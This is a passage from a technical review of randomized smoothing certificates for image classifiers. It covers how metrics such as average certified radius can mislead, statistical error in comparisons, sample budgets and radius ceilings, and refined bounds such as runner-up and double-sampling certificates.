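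*MACER* had already dealt with this steepness in training. Maximising the radius directly made the gradients explode, so its loss function stops rewarding increases in an input's radius beyond a certain size.

Averaging over inputs makes the ACR a bad metric, because a longer radius on an image that was already safe can hide the loss of a certificate on another image. The steep rise of the radius with p_A is not a flaw by itself. Improvement doesn't have to be measured in units of p_A, and cutting a network's error on noisy copies from 1% to 0.1% does extend the guarantee.

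### What a higher ACR meant in practice

To see how much the metric mattered, Sun and colleagues surveyed papers at four leading machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found 13 on general-purpose smoothing methods that use the standard certificate. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the state of the art. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven made their claim on ACR alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

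They then compared several such methods with Gaussian training, which simply trains on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, every specialised method had a higher ACR and lower accuracy at radius 0 than Gaussian training at all three noise levels. The following figures are for σ = 1.0. CAT-RS, a 2023 method, treats easy and hard inputs differently. The last row is explained below.

| Training | ACR | R = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
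| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Easy inputs only | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

Accuracy at radius 0 is roughly the share of images whose correct class wins more than half of the noisy votes. CAT-RS lost 8.3 points of accuracy at radius 0 and gained 11.9 points at radius 2.5. Gradient sizes during training are consistent with this shift. At σ = 0.5, the average gradient from easy images (p_A above one half) was 0.45 times as large as that from hard images under Gaussian training and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS.

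Sun and colleagues then tried to raise the ACR by deliberately neglecting hard images. Partway through training, they discarded images with a low p_A, which removed 42% of the training set at σ = 1.0. They sampled each remaining image more often the larger its certified radius was, and searched for noise that would still fool the network on easy images. This method, shown in the last row of the table, had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at every noise level. On ImageNet, its ACR gain over Gaussian training was between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain.

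That is good evidence that a high ACR cannot show whether a method works well across the whole data distribution, but weaker evidence that every method with a high ACR loses accuracy on hard inputs. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both had 43.6% accuracy at radius 0, and CAT-RS was more accurate at every larger radius in the table. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, discarding hard images without the other two changes raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 0.1 points. Sun and colleagues themselves accept that the field made real progress at large radii.

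### Reporting the distribution of p_A

For a fixed sample budget and failure probability, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the fixed-noise envelope, which is the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When the budget varies, they recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large N such as 100,000. p_A has to mean the probability of the correct class, so that a confidently misclassified image has a value close to 0 rather than 1.

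Suppose someone wants the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for σ = 1, but can draw only 100 samples per input and accepts α = 0.01. Searching over p_A, they find that an input needs a p_A of at least 0.81, compared with 0.69 if sampling were unlimited. For the network trained on easy inputs, 31.6% of the test set has a p_A that high, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. Repeating the calculation at other radii gives the whole curve without running the network again.

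A radius can also be converted back to p_A, so the tables in existing papers give a coarse distribution of p_A. At σ = 0.25, for example, certified accuracies at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give only four points of the distribution, at p_A of about 0.5, 0.84, 0.977 and 0.9987.

If one model has at least as large a share of inputs with p_A above each threshold from 0.5 to 1 as another, it is at least as good at every radius and every budget. If neither model does, their distributions cross and neither is better overall. At σ = 0.5, for example, CAT-RS beats the earlier method SmoothMix at every threshold. The network trained on easy inputs has the highest ACR but is the worst of all the models below p_A = 0.75.

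With one fixed Gaussian noise level and the standard certificate, the distribution of p_A and the value of σ are a sufficient report. Each radius depends on nothing else about the input, apart from sampling error. The ACR follows as well: *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes it as an integral of the radius over the density of p_A from 0.5 to 1. For many refined certificates the distribution is not enough:

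- Ellipsoids. If every input has the same noise pattern, p_A and the pattern together determine the region. If the pattern varies, two inputs with the same p_A can have different enclosed radii, so the report also needs the semi-axes for each input.
- Per-input noise. The same p_A gives a radius four times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.25. There may also be a second limit. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and another to classify. The final radius is the smaller of two radii, one within which the choice of noise stays the same and one within which the class does.
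- Bounds that use more than p_A. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a radius which also uses the runner-up's probability can be positive when p_A is below one half. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20, it is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)), or about 0.36σ. The standard certificate gives nothing.

In these cases, the safest report is a file with one row per test input that lists the noise, the vote counts, any additional measurements and the resulting radius.

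Sun and colleagues seem to have received no published reply, and the field has followed their advice only in part. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which shares three of their four authors, compares methods by certified accuracy at each radius. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) still reports the ACR, along with the ACR divided by σ. Dividing by σ makes sense for embeddings because the noise has to match their scale, but for images it can reverse a ranking. Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 has ACRs of 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which become 1.94, 1.12 and 0.53 after division. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses each method's noise level by maximising the area under its certified accuracy curve, the quantity Sun and colleagues wanted to retire, or by minimising its mean error.

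### Test-set error and paired differences

Certified accuracy is a proportion measured on a sample of images. If the true value is p and the test set has n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet, because certification is slow. At 50% certified accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on ImageNet, so a 95% interval for the ImageNet figure extends more than 4 points either way. This sampling error is separate from the failure probability α, and taking additional noisy copies of each image does not reduce it.

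Results for subgroups are even less certain. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) evaluates CIFAR-10 on 500 images, 50 per class. With 50 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Taking the worst class also biases the result downward. If all ten classes had a true certified accuracy of 50%, the lowest of the ten measured values would average about 39%.

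Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest. Some images are easy for both methods and some are hard for both, so much of the error from the choice of images cancels. Let b be the number of images that only the new method certifies at a given radius, and c the number that only the old one certifies. The gain is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

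Images on which the methods agree contribute almost nothing to this error.

On ImageNet at radius 1.5, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports certified accuracy of 33.6% for its own method and 30.8% for the earlier one. All percentages in that comparison are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a test set of 500 images. The gain would then be a net 14 images. Treating the two results as independent gives a gain of 2.8 points with a standard error of 3.0, which is no evidence of a difference. The paired standard error would be 1.0 if the new method gained 20 images and lost 6, making the gain convincing, but 2.1 if it gained 64 and lost 50, in which case the gain could easily be chance. The published percentages fit both cases, so distinguishing them requires the per-image results.

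Pairing works best when the new method is a tighter bound on the same classifier, computed from the same noisy samples. If the new radius can never be smaller than the old one, c is zero, and the only uncertainty is how large the gain would be on other images.

The same reasoning applies to the ACR. If two sets of radii have equal spread and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − ρ). At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the ACR was 0.760 for Sun and colleagues' training recipe and 0.757 for CAT-RS. The certified accuracies of CAT-RS imply that its individual radii have a standard deviation of roughly 0.75, so an unpaired difference on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.011. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the paired error would be about 0.003, as large as the lead.

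Pairing does not account for randomness in training, so measuring that randomness requires several training runs. Three runs of the recipe at σ = 0.25 had a mean ACR of 0.5613 and a standard deviation of 0.0022. CAT-RS scored 0.562, so the recipe's lead of 0.002 at that noise level disappears when the runs are averaged. At σ = 1.0, its lead is 0.028, much larger than the standard deviation of 0.0003.

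### Relative and absolute gains

Papers often express a gain as a percentage of the baseline. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports ImageNet gains over the earlier method of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which correspond to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points of certified accuracy. At radius 2.0, which is not among the headline figures, the method certifies 17.0% of images, 8.2 points below the earlier method's 25.2%.

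Relative gains are especially misleading at large radii, where the baseline is small. On CIFAR-10, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* raises certified accuracy from 39.15% to 45.27% at radius 0.5 and from 2.34% to 3.14% at radius 2.5. The first gain is 6.1 points and the second 0.8, but as percentages of the baseline they are 16% and 34%, so the smaller improvement looks twice as large. In the table for σ = 1.0 above, moving from Gaussian training to training on easy inputs gains 13.8 points at radius 2.5 and loses 9.5 points at radius 0, but the relative changes are a 600% gain and an 18% loss.

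*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* reports improvements of up to 182.6% at larger radii, which alone could mean a rise from 3% to 8.5% or from 30% to 85%. Relative improvement is undefined when the baseline is zero. At its largest radius, the regression method of *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* certifies 5% of the data and its competitors roughly none. The mean error of 1.94° given for that radius covers only the certified 5%, so it too is weak evidence of the method's overall performance.

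Small baselines also make the ratio noisy. A baseline certified accuracy of 2% on 500 images corresponds to ten images and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, nearly a third of its value. Certifying five more images is a relative gain of 50% and an absolute gain of one point.

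## Sample budgets, confidence and computing time

More votes give a larger certified radius even if the classifier and the theorem stay the same. The gain is small for most inputs but large for those on which nearly all votes agree, and these inputs also largely determine the ACR and certified accuracy at large radii.

### The radius ceiling

The largest radius comes from a unanimous vote, for which p_low solves pᴺ = α. The ceiling is therefore

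R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001, in multiples of σ, alongside the radii of inputs with less agreement.

| N | 60% of votes agree | 90% | 99% | 100% (ceiling) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.128 | 1.114 | 1.978 | 2.463 |
| 10,000 | 0.214 | 1.229 | 2.212 | 3.199 |
| 50,000 | 0.236 | 1.258 | 2.275 | 3.637 |
| 100,000 | 0.241 | 1.265 | 2.290 | 3.811 |
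| 200,000 | 0.245 | 1.270 | 2.301 | 3.979 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.249 | 1.276 | 2.315 | 4.347 |
| Unlimited | 0.253 | 1.282 | 2.326 | none |

Doubling the number of samples from 50,000 to 100,000 raises the maximum certifiable radius by 4.8%. For an input with 99% agreement, the same doubling raises the certified radius by only 0.7%, and unlimited sampling would add another 1.6%.

The effect on certified accuracy is more abrupt. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) certified the same ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5 in two ways that took equally long. Certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 0 with 144,400 votes for every image, and 29.8% with up to 500,000 votes for some images and fewer for others. The largest radius that can be certified is 1.95 with 144,400 votes and 2.10 with 500,000, so the first scheme could not certify any image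 at radius 2.0.

A new certificate that uses twice the samples therefore has to beat the standard bound computed with the same number of samples. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) makes this matched comparison, using 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 on ImageNet for both its own certificate and the standard one. The standard ceiling at 1,250,000 samples is 4.40σ, 15% above the usual 3.81σ. Anyone who compares the new ImageNet radii with a table from another paper could easily attribute that 15% to the certificate rather than to the extra samples.

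The ceiling is partly a result of the confidence bound. A count of votes can take only N + 1 values, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually more conservative than α requires. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, removes this excess by adding a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and proves that no other valid bound is tighter. For unanimous votes, his formula gives p_low = (α/W)^(1/N), which is never below the ordinary value. At N = 100,000, the median ceiling rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. But for one unanimous input in a thousand, W is smaller than α and the formula puts no limit on the radius. This is consistent with the guarantee, because α allows for that many failures, but a single such input would make the ACR infinite.

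### Dividing the failure probability

Some refined certificates need a second estimate besides p_A, such as its slope or the probability of the runner-up class. The certificate may be false if either estimate fails, so the two must share α. If each gets α/2, the ceiling at N = 100,000 falls from 3.81σ to 3.79σ, and the radius at 99% agreement falls from 2.290σ to 2.288σ. A refined certificate can therefore have a slightly smaller radius than the standard one on the easiest inputs, where the extra information helps little.

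Even a much finer division lowers the ceiling only slightly. Dividing α = 0.001 by 1,000 gives α², and (α²)^(1/N) equals α^(2/N), so the ceiling is the same as with half as many samples at the original α, 3.64σ.

That case arises on ImageNet. To use the runner-up's probability, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* starts with a separate confidence bound for each of the c classes, at level α/c. It then uses a pilot sample to group the unlikely classes together, which reduces the number of bounds. With three groups, the level is α/3 and the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 3.77σ.

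The paper also argues that α/2 is not enough and that earlier work, including Voráček's, was wrong to use it. The objection holds for a procedure that picks the leading class from the same votes it uses for the bounds, but it seems not to apply to the standard procedure, which uses separate votes to pick the leading class. The true runner-up is then one fixed class, and the largest upper bound is at least as high as that class's bound. Only two bounds have to hold, so α/2 for each is enough.

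### Choosing and certifying with the same votes

Suppose someone runs the standard procedure ten times on an input, with new noise each time, and reports the largest radius. Each run has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a false radius, and the largest radius is false if any of the ten is. The chance of a false certificate is therefore up to 1%.

Choosing parameters has the same effect. A method that tries several settings and keeps the one with the largest radius tends to keep a setting whose votes were favorable by chance. If it then certifies with those same votes, the reported robustness is partly due to chance.

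One valid remedy is to choose a candidate with one set of votes and certify it with another. The other is to divide α by the number of candidates, so that all the bounds hold at once. Dividing α among ten candidates, with 100,000 votes for each, gives a ceiling of 3.74σ. Splitting 100,000 votes evenly between choosing and certifying gives a lower ceiling of 3.64σ, although a small pilot sample is often enough for the choice. Dividing α works only for a fixed list of candidates, so an optimiser that adjusts noise scales continuously needs fresh votes for certification.

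*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tunes an acceptance threshold by binary search, which introduces bias if the same noise draws are then used to check the threshold. Its more computationally demanding version uses separate noise draws for tuning and checking. Both steps can use the same images, because the bias comes from reusing the noise. If the check fails, repeating it with new noise requires dividing the allowed failure probability again.

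### What equal compute can mean

Two methods can have the same budget in one sense and very different budgets in another:

- Equal N per estimate. This isolates the certificate when both methods make one estimate. A method that certifies two smoothed classifiers for each input, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* does, uses 2N queries.
- Equal total queries. This also counts the pilot votes, the votes that choose the label, and any search for noise parameters, such as the optimisation that ANCER runs for each input.
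- Equal wall-clock time. This depends on the hardware and the network as well as the method. Chen and colleagues' timings imply about 21 seconds for 100,000 votes on one CIFAR-10 image, while another group reports 11.5 seconds.
- Equal training cost. A specialised base classifier or an auxiliary network can take many hours to prepare before it certifies anything. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many inputs it will serve.

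Equal total queries on the same base classifier is the fairest of these for judging whether a bound is tighter. The table above also shows how much of a gain a mismatch in N could explain. Increasing N from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises the radius by 14% when the votes are unanimous and by 1% when 99% of them agree. The extra votes therefore cannot account for a 20% gain at a moderate radius, but they can account for any gain in certified accuracy at radii between the two ceilings.

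Wall-clock time matters more to someone deploying the system. At N = 100,000, Chen and colleagues needed 962 minutes for 500 ImageNet images on one graphics card, or almost two minutes per image.

### The same guarantee from fewer votes

Most of the usual 100,000 votes are unnecessary when checking only whether an input is robust at a given radius. At α = 0.001, 40 unanimous votes certify a radius of σ, 301 certify 2σ, and 5,114 certify 3σ, but 4σ takes about 218,000.

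*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses this to sample in stages. It fixes a target radius and draws a small batch of votes. It then certifies the radius, stops if an upper confidence bound suggests that certification will fail, or draws a much larger batch of fresh votes. The stages have to share one failure probability.

The standard procedure uses all of α on one test, so nobody may look at the result and then decide to draw more votes. Voráček allows this by replacing the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. One version updates the bound whenever the number of votes reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and gives that update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities sum to α over all k ≥ 1. At 131,072 votes (2¹⁷), the ceiling is 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ when that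 number is fixed in advance. The option to stop at any time therefore reduces the radius by about 4% for a unanimous input that uses the full budget.

Both methods suit certified accuracy at a chosen radius. They are less useful for the ACR, which needs a radius for every input. Chen and colleagues' input-specific sampling does provide one:

1. Draw a pilot of 1,000 votes, 1% of the maximum budget, and compute a rough interval for p_A.
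2. Look up the smallest number of votes that would keep the radius within a chosen tolerance of the full-budget radius, for any p_A in the interval.
3. Draw the remaining votes and compute the radius as usual.

On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, with a tolerance of 0.05, this reduced the average number of votes per image from 100,000 to 25,987 and the time from 962 minutes to 250. Chen and colleagues also made the right comparison, giving every image 26,000 votes. That took the same time but gave an ACR of 0.917 instead of 0.958, because it lowered the largest radius that could be certified, which the easiest images reach, from 3.81 to 3.46.

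However, this method has an advantage on ACR because it takes votes away from hard images. An image with a full-budget radius below the tolerance may get no votes beyond the pilot. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, input-specific sampling had a higher ACR than a fixed budget using the same amount of computation (0.492 compared with 0.483), but it certified fewer images at radius 0.5 (49.4% compared with 52.0%). It certified more images at radius 0.75 and fewer at the smaller radii.

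Chen and colleagues include the pilot votes in the final bound, even though they used those votes to decide how many more to draw. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the number of votes is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover this reuse. Their two propositions don't cover it either, because they concern the loss of radius. The effect is probably small when the pilot is 1,000 votes out of tens of thousands. Leaving the pilot out of the final count would remove the problem but require 1,000 extra queries per image.

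The simplest way to save computing time is to use fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. The reduction varies a lot between inputs. Going from 100,000 to 1,000 samples reduces the radius by 47% when 60% of the votes agree, 12% at 90% agreement, 14% at 99%, and 35% when the vote is unanimous.

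Each of these methods can be combined with a refined certificate that relies on vote counts. If a paper introduces both a method of this kind and a refined certificate, it needs a baseline in which the standard certificate uses the same sampling scheme.

### Predicted radii

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) train a second network to predict the vote shares from a clean image. On CIFAR-10, the prediction takes 18 to 25 milliseconds, while 100,000 real votes take 11.5 seconds. They still draw a small number of votes to check the label, and use the second network only for the radius.

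To get that radius, they multiply the predicted share by 100,000 and put the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were an actual vote count. The formula accounts for sampling error, which a prediction doesn't have, but not for prediction error. The failure probability of the resulting radius is therefore unknown and can't be assumed to be 0.001.

Predicted radii are often much too large. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared predicted and sampled radii on images where both were above 0.25. Depending on the network and the noise level, the predicted radius was too high on 19% to 23% of the whole test set, by 27% to 37% on average. At σ = 0.25, the overestimated images had an average sampled radius of about 0.53. A small excess may be harmless because a sampled radius is a lower bound, but sampling error typically accounts for only about 1.5% of a radius of that size. The classifier's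 output may still stay the same within the longer radius, since the standard bound is often pessimistic, but this is unproven.

Summary statistics do not show that the method overstates the radius of about one image in five. Because underestimates are more common than overestimates, the ACR at σ = 0.25 is lower for the predictions (0.38 to 0.39) than for real votes (0.435). The curves of certified accuracy also look alike. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, for example, the smallest predictor gives 43.1% and sampling gives 42.7%. From these figures alone, the method would look like a slightly conservative approximation.

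The speed comparison also leaves out most of the computing time. The predictor learns from images with 100,000 votes each, and collecting those votes took 180 to 190 hours. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the method saves time only after it has been applied to roughly 50,000 new images. Certifying the 10,000 test images by ordinary sampling would take about 32 hours.

A prediction can still help without weakening the guarantee if it is used only to choose how many votes to draw. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work: a network that also estimates its own uncertainty.

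### Guarantees that hold on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also replaces most of the votes with a quick test, but it controls how often the test is wrong. Its method, ProxC, adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and accepts the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, ProxC runs the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and measures how often the quick test accepts an image that the certificate rejects. A smoothing bound then extends the result from clean images to perturbed ones.

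The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs. With the default tolerance of 5%, at most 5% of future inputs will, on average, be approved even though an attack within the radius has changed their prediction. The standard certificate limits the chance of error to 0.1% for each input separately. On 10,000 inputs, that allows an expected 10 false certificates, compared with 500 for ProxC.

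These are ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14. "Certified" is the share of images that the method certifies, whether or not the predicted label is correct.

| Method | Guarantee | Certified | Certified and correct | Forward passes per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard smoothing | each input | 70.06% | 56.08% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | average | 56.11% | 48.53% | 51 |

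The paper reports a speedup of 1,950 times for the certification step alone and 39 times from start to finish. The overall speedup is smaller because choosing the label still takes 50 votes. The overall figure is the relevant one for anyone who needs a prediction as well as a certificate.

At such a small radius, the standard procedure doesn't need many votes either. With 50 votes to choose the label and another 50 to compute the bound, it can give a per-input guarantee at α = 0.001 whenever at least 42 of the second 50 agree with the label. ProxC's advantage also shrinks at larger radii. At radius 0.5, it certifies and correctly classifies 28.0% of images, compared with 47.6% for standard smoothing. The paper reports no result for ProxC with this network at radius 0.75.

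The 5% is a share of all inputs, so the error rate among approved inputs can be higher. If ProxC approves 56% of images, up to 8.9% of the approvals could be false without violating the guarantee. At radius 0.5, where it approves 29%, up to 17% could be false. The measured error rates were much lower, at 2.29% and 0.26% of all images.

In a second mode, ProxC sends every image it rejects to the full certificate. This takes 829 forward passes on average and approves 72.35% of images, more than the 70.06% that standard smoothing certifies. The 2.29-point difference equals the measured false-approval rate. The extra approvals are all images that the full certificate rejects, so they are not evidence of a tighter bound.

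Errors can also be concentrated in particular classes or groups of inputs, because the guarantee covers only the average. The paper acknowledges that the error rate may exceed 5% in rare classes. The guarantee also assumes that clean inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who can choose the clean image to start from could pick the kinds that the faster test handles badly. The paper suggests uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the slower certificate.

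## Tighter bounds for the same smoothed classifier

A new bound is easy to compare with the standard one when both apply to the same smoothed classifier. The predictions and the true radius stay the same and both certified regions are ℓ2 balls, so a larger certified radius means a tighter bound. The comparison still depends on how many votes each bound used and which version of the standard bound is the baseline.

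### Two forms of the Gaussian baseline

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) treats all the other classes as a single rival. The other form that Cohen and colleagues proved also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Under a perturbation of length r, the winning class keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and any rival gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal at r = R. The merged form is the special case where the runner-up takes every remaining vote, p_B = 1 − p_A. Otherwise, the runner-up form gives a larger radius. The radii below assume exact probabilities and are in multiples of σ.

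| p_A | p_B | Merged rivals | Runner-up form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | none | 0.199 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.253 | 0.767 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.282 | 1.463 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 2.326 | 2.602 |

In the first row, the winning class leads by 15 points, but the merged form counts the other 55% of votes as if they all belonged to one rival, so it certifies nothing.

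The two forms differ most when the remaining votes are spread over many classes, which is more likely with heavy noise and with ImageNet's thousand classes. The forms are identical when there are only two classes.

Voráček notes that the merged form is the usual convention. Li and colleagues follow it because bounding every class separately needs more samples. If a paper uses the runner-up form for its own method and the merged form for its baseline, its reported improvement includes a gain that has been available since 2019. In the third row of the table, that mismatch alone would triple the radius.

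According to *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, an approach by Dvijotham and colleagues uses the probabilities of all classes and obtains slightly better certificates.

### Dividing the risk among classes

With a finite number of votes, the runner-up form needs a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. Giving each of the c classes its own bound at level α/c is known as a Bonferroni correction. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a correction of this kind to estimate the margin between classes. The grouping method of *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* needs fewer bounds because it merges unlikely classes:

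1. Draw 100 pilot votes. Give the two most frequent classes a group each and put all the others into a third group.
2. While the third group has more pilot votes than the runner-up, move its largest class into a group of its own.
3. Draw fresh votes and bound each group's probability, dividing α by the number of groups.
4. Put the lower bound for the leading class and the largest upper bound among the other groups into the runner-up formula.

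Merging is safe because a group's probability is at least as large as that of any class in it. On ImageNet, the procedure typically ended with three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes.

To see what this gains, take an ImageNet image with 45% of the votes for the leading class, 30% for the runner-up and 25% spread over other classes. With α = 0.001, the certified radius in multiples of σ is about:

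| Failure probability per bound | 10,000 votes | 100,000 votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α/1000, one bound per class | 0.139 | 0.180 |
| α/3, three groups | 0.156 | 0.186 |
| α/2, leading class and runner-up | 0.157 | 0.186 |

Grouping increases the radius by 12% with 10,000 votes but by only 3% with 100,000. It gives no improvement over using α/2, which is also valid if separate votes choose the leading class. The usual baseline certifies nothing here, and most of the improvement over it comes from the runner-up formula.

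The experiments used 10,000 votes, a tenth of the usual budget, which is where grouping helps most. They covered 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the same network, noise and number of votes for every bound. The comparison is matched for complete procedures, but both the formula and the division of α change between the merged baseline and the new method.

The paper shows its results only as curves. The runner-up form with one bound per class certified more than the merged form at high noise levels, where votes are more scattered, and less at low noise levels. Grouping stayed close to whichever was better, and its gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

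### Using the smoothness of the network

The same paper derives a second, larger radius from a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The standard proof allows Φ⁻¹(p_A) to change by up to 1/σ per unit of distance. A base classifier can reach that rate only if its output jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. If the network instead returns a score between 0 and 1 that changes by at most L per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), the average score under noise must change more slowly, and the certified radius grows.

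The effect depends strongly on the noise. When the average score is 0.5 and L = 4, the paper's formula lowers the maximum rate by 16% at σ = 0.12, which would lengthen a small radius by about 18%. At σ = 0.5, the rate falls by only 1%, because that much noise already smooths out a steep boundary. The CIFAR-10 experiment used σ = 0.12 for smoothing, although the network had been trained with noise of 0.5. This combination favours the new bound.

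The baseline in that experiment used the same network, noise, and method for computing confidence bounds, but the paper doesn't prove that the larger radius holds. It estimates L by searching for steep places near the input, and the search can miss the steepest one. The paper also evaluates the rate of change only at the input, while a certificate has to cover the whole ball. It therefore presents the result as an approximation that helps explain why networks withstand attacks beyond their certified radii.

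Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a guaranteed value of L. For ResNet-110, a standard network, that product ranges from about 10 billion to 3 trillion, while the local estimates lie between 3.8 and 235. LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, has a guaranteed value of 6 after training with σ = 0.5. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the gain at an even vote would be about 8%.

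### Why extra information can reduce a certificate

If the probabilities are known exactly, another measurement of the base classifier can never reduce the certified radius, though it may not increase it either. The certificate covers the worst classifier consistent with all the measurements, and a new measurement can only rule classifiers out.

In practice, however, the second measurement takes votes away from estimating p_A. Suppose a method uses 50,000 of its 100,000 votes to estimate p_A and the rest to estimate another quantity, with a failure probability of α/2 for each. If the second measurement is uninformative, the radius falls from 0.828σ to 0.821σ (about 1%) for an input with 80% agreement, and from 3.81σ to 3.61σ (5%) for a unanimous input.

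The second measurement also has sampling error, so the certificate has to hold for every pair of values within the two confidence intervals. If the second quantity is hard to estimate, its interval may be too wide to exclude the worst classifier, even when the exact value would exclude it.

### Double sampling

Li and colleagues published the most thoroughly tested certificate of this kind in 2022. Their method, double sampling randomized smoothing (DSRS), also measures how often the base classifier returns the winning class under a second noise distribution. The smoothed classifier still uses only the original noise to make predictions. For each input, the procedure is as follows:

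1. Draw 50,000 copies with the original noise and compute a confidence interval for p_A.
2. Draw 50,000 copies with the second noise and compute an interval for q_A, the probability of the same class under that noise.
3. For a candidate radius, find the worst base classifier consistent with both intervals and check whether its vote stays above one half.
4. Repeat step 3 with other radii, using binary search to find the largest one that passes.

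Each interval has a failure probability of α/2. For a single noise, the worst classifier depends on the ratio between the shifted and the original density. With two noises, this classifier returns the winning class wherever the shifted density is below a weighted sum of the two densities at the original input, with weights chosen to match p_A and q_A. This calculation takes 3 to 11 seconds per input, compared with about 200 seconds for the sampling on ImageNet.

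**What the second noise adds.** A simplified example shows why q_A helps. Suppose the noise on each copy of a CIFAR-10 image has σ = 0.4 or σ = 0.6, with equal probability. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of the noise is almost always close to 22 in one case and 33 in the other, so it reveals which level was used. If the base classifier is right on a share p₁ of the weakly noised copies and p₂ of the strongly noised ones, the certified radius is

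R = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)) / (1/0.4 + 1/0.6).

If the classifier is right on 80% of all copies, the standard certificate uses only this average and must assume the worst split. Double sampling also measures p₁, which together with the average gives p₂.

| Correct with weak noise | Correct with strong noise | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (worst split) | 80% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.43 |
| 95% | 65% | 0.49 |
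| 99% | 61% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 60% | unlimited |

The radius grows as the errors become more concentrated in the strongly noised copies. In the last row, half of the copies are always classified correctly, and in this idealised model a perturbation can't change that. But no finite sample can establish that p₁ is exactly 1. With 50,000 unanimous votes under the weak noise and 50,000 votes under the mixture, the radius is about 0.92, still more than twice the standard radius.

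Li and colleagues prove a similar result for realistic noise. If the base classifier makes no errors within a ball that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise, double sampling can certify a radius of at least 0.02σ√d when the dimension d is sufficiently large. The standard certificate does not grow with d unless p_A does. In simulations that allowed for sampling error, the radius from double sampling lost most of its growth with d but was still larger than the standard one.

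This method needed a different noise distribution because ordinary Gaussian noise vectors hardly vary in length. On CIFAR-10, 80% of them are within 1.6% of the typical length. A second distribution that keeps only the shorter vectors therefore overlaps with the original either so much or so little that it provides almost no new information. Li and colleagues report only marginal gains with Gaussian noise.

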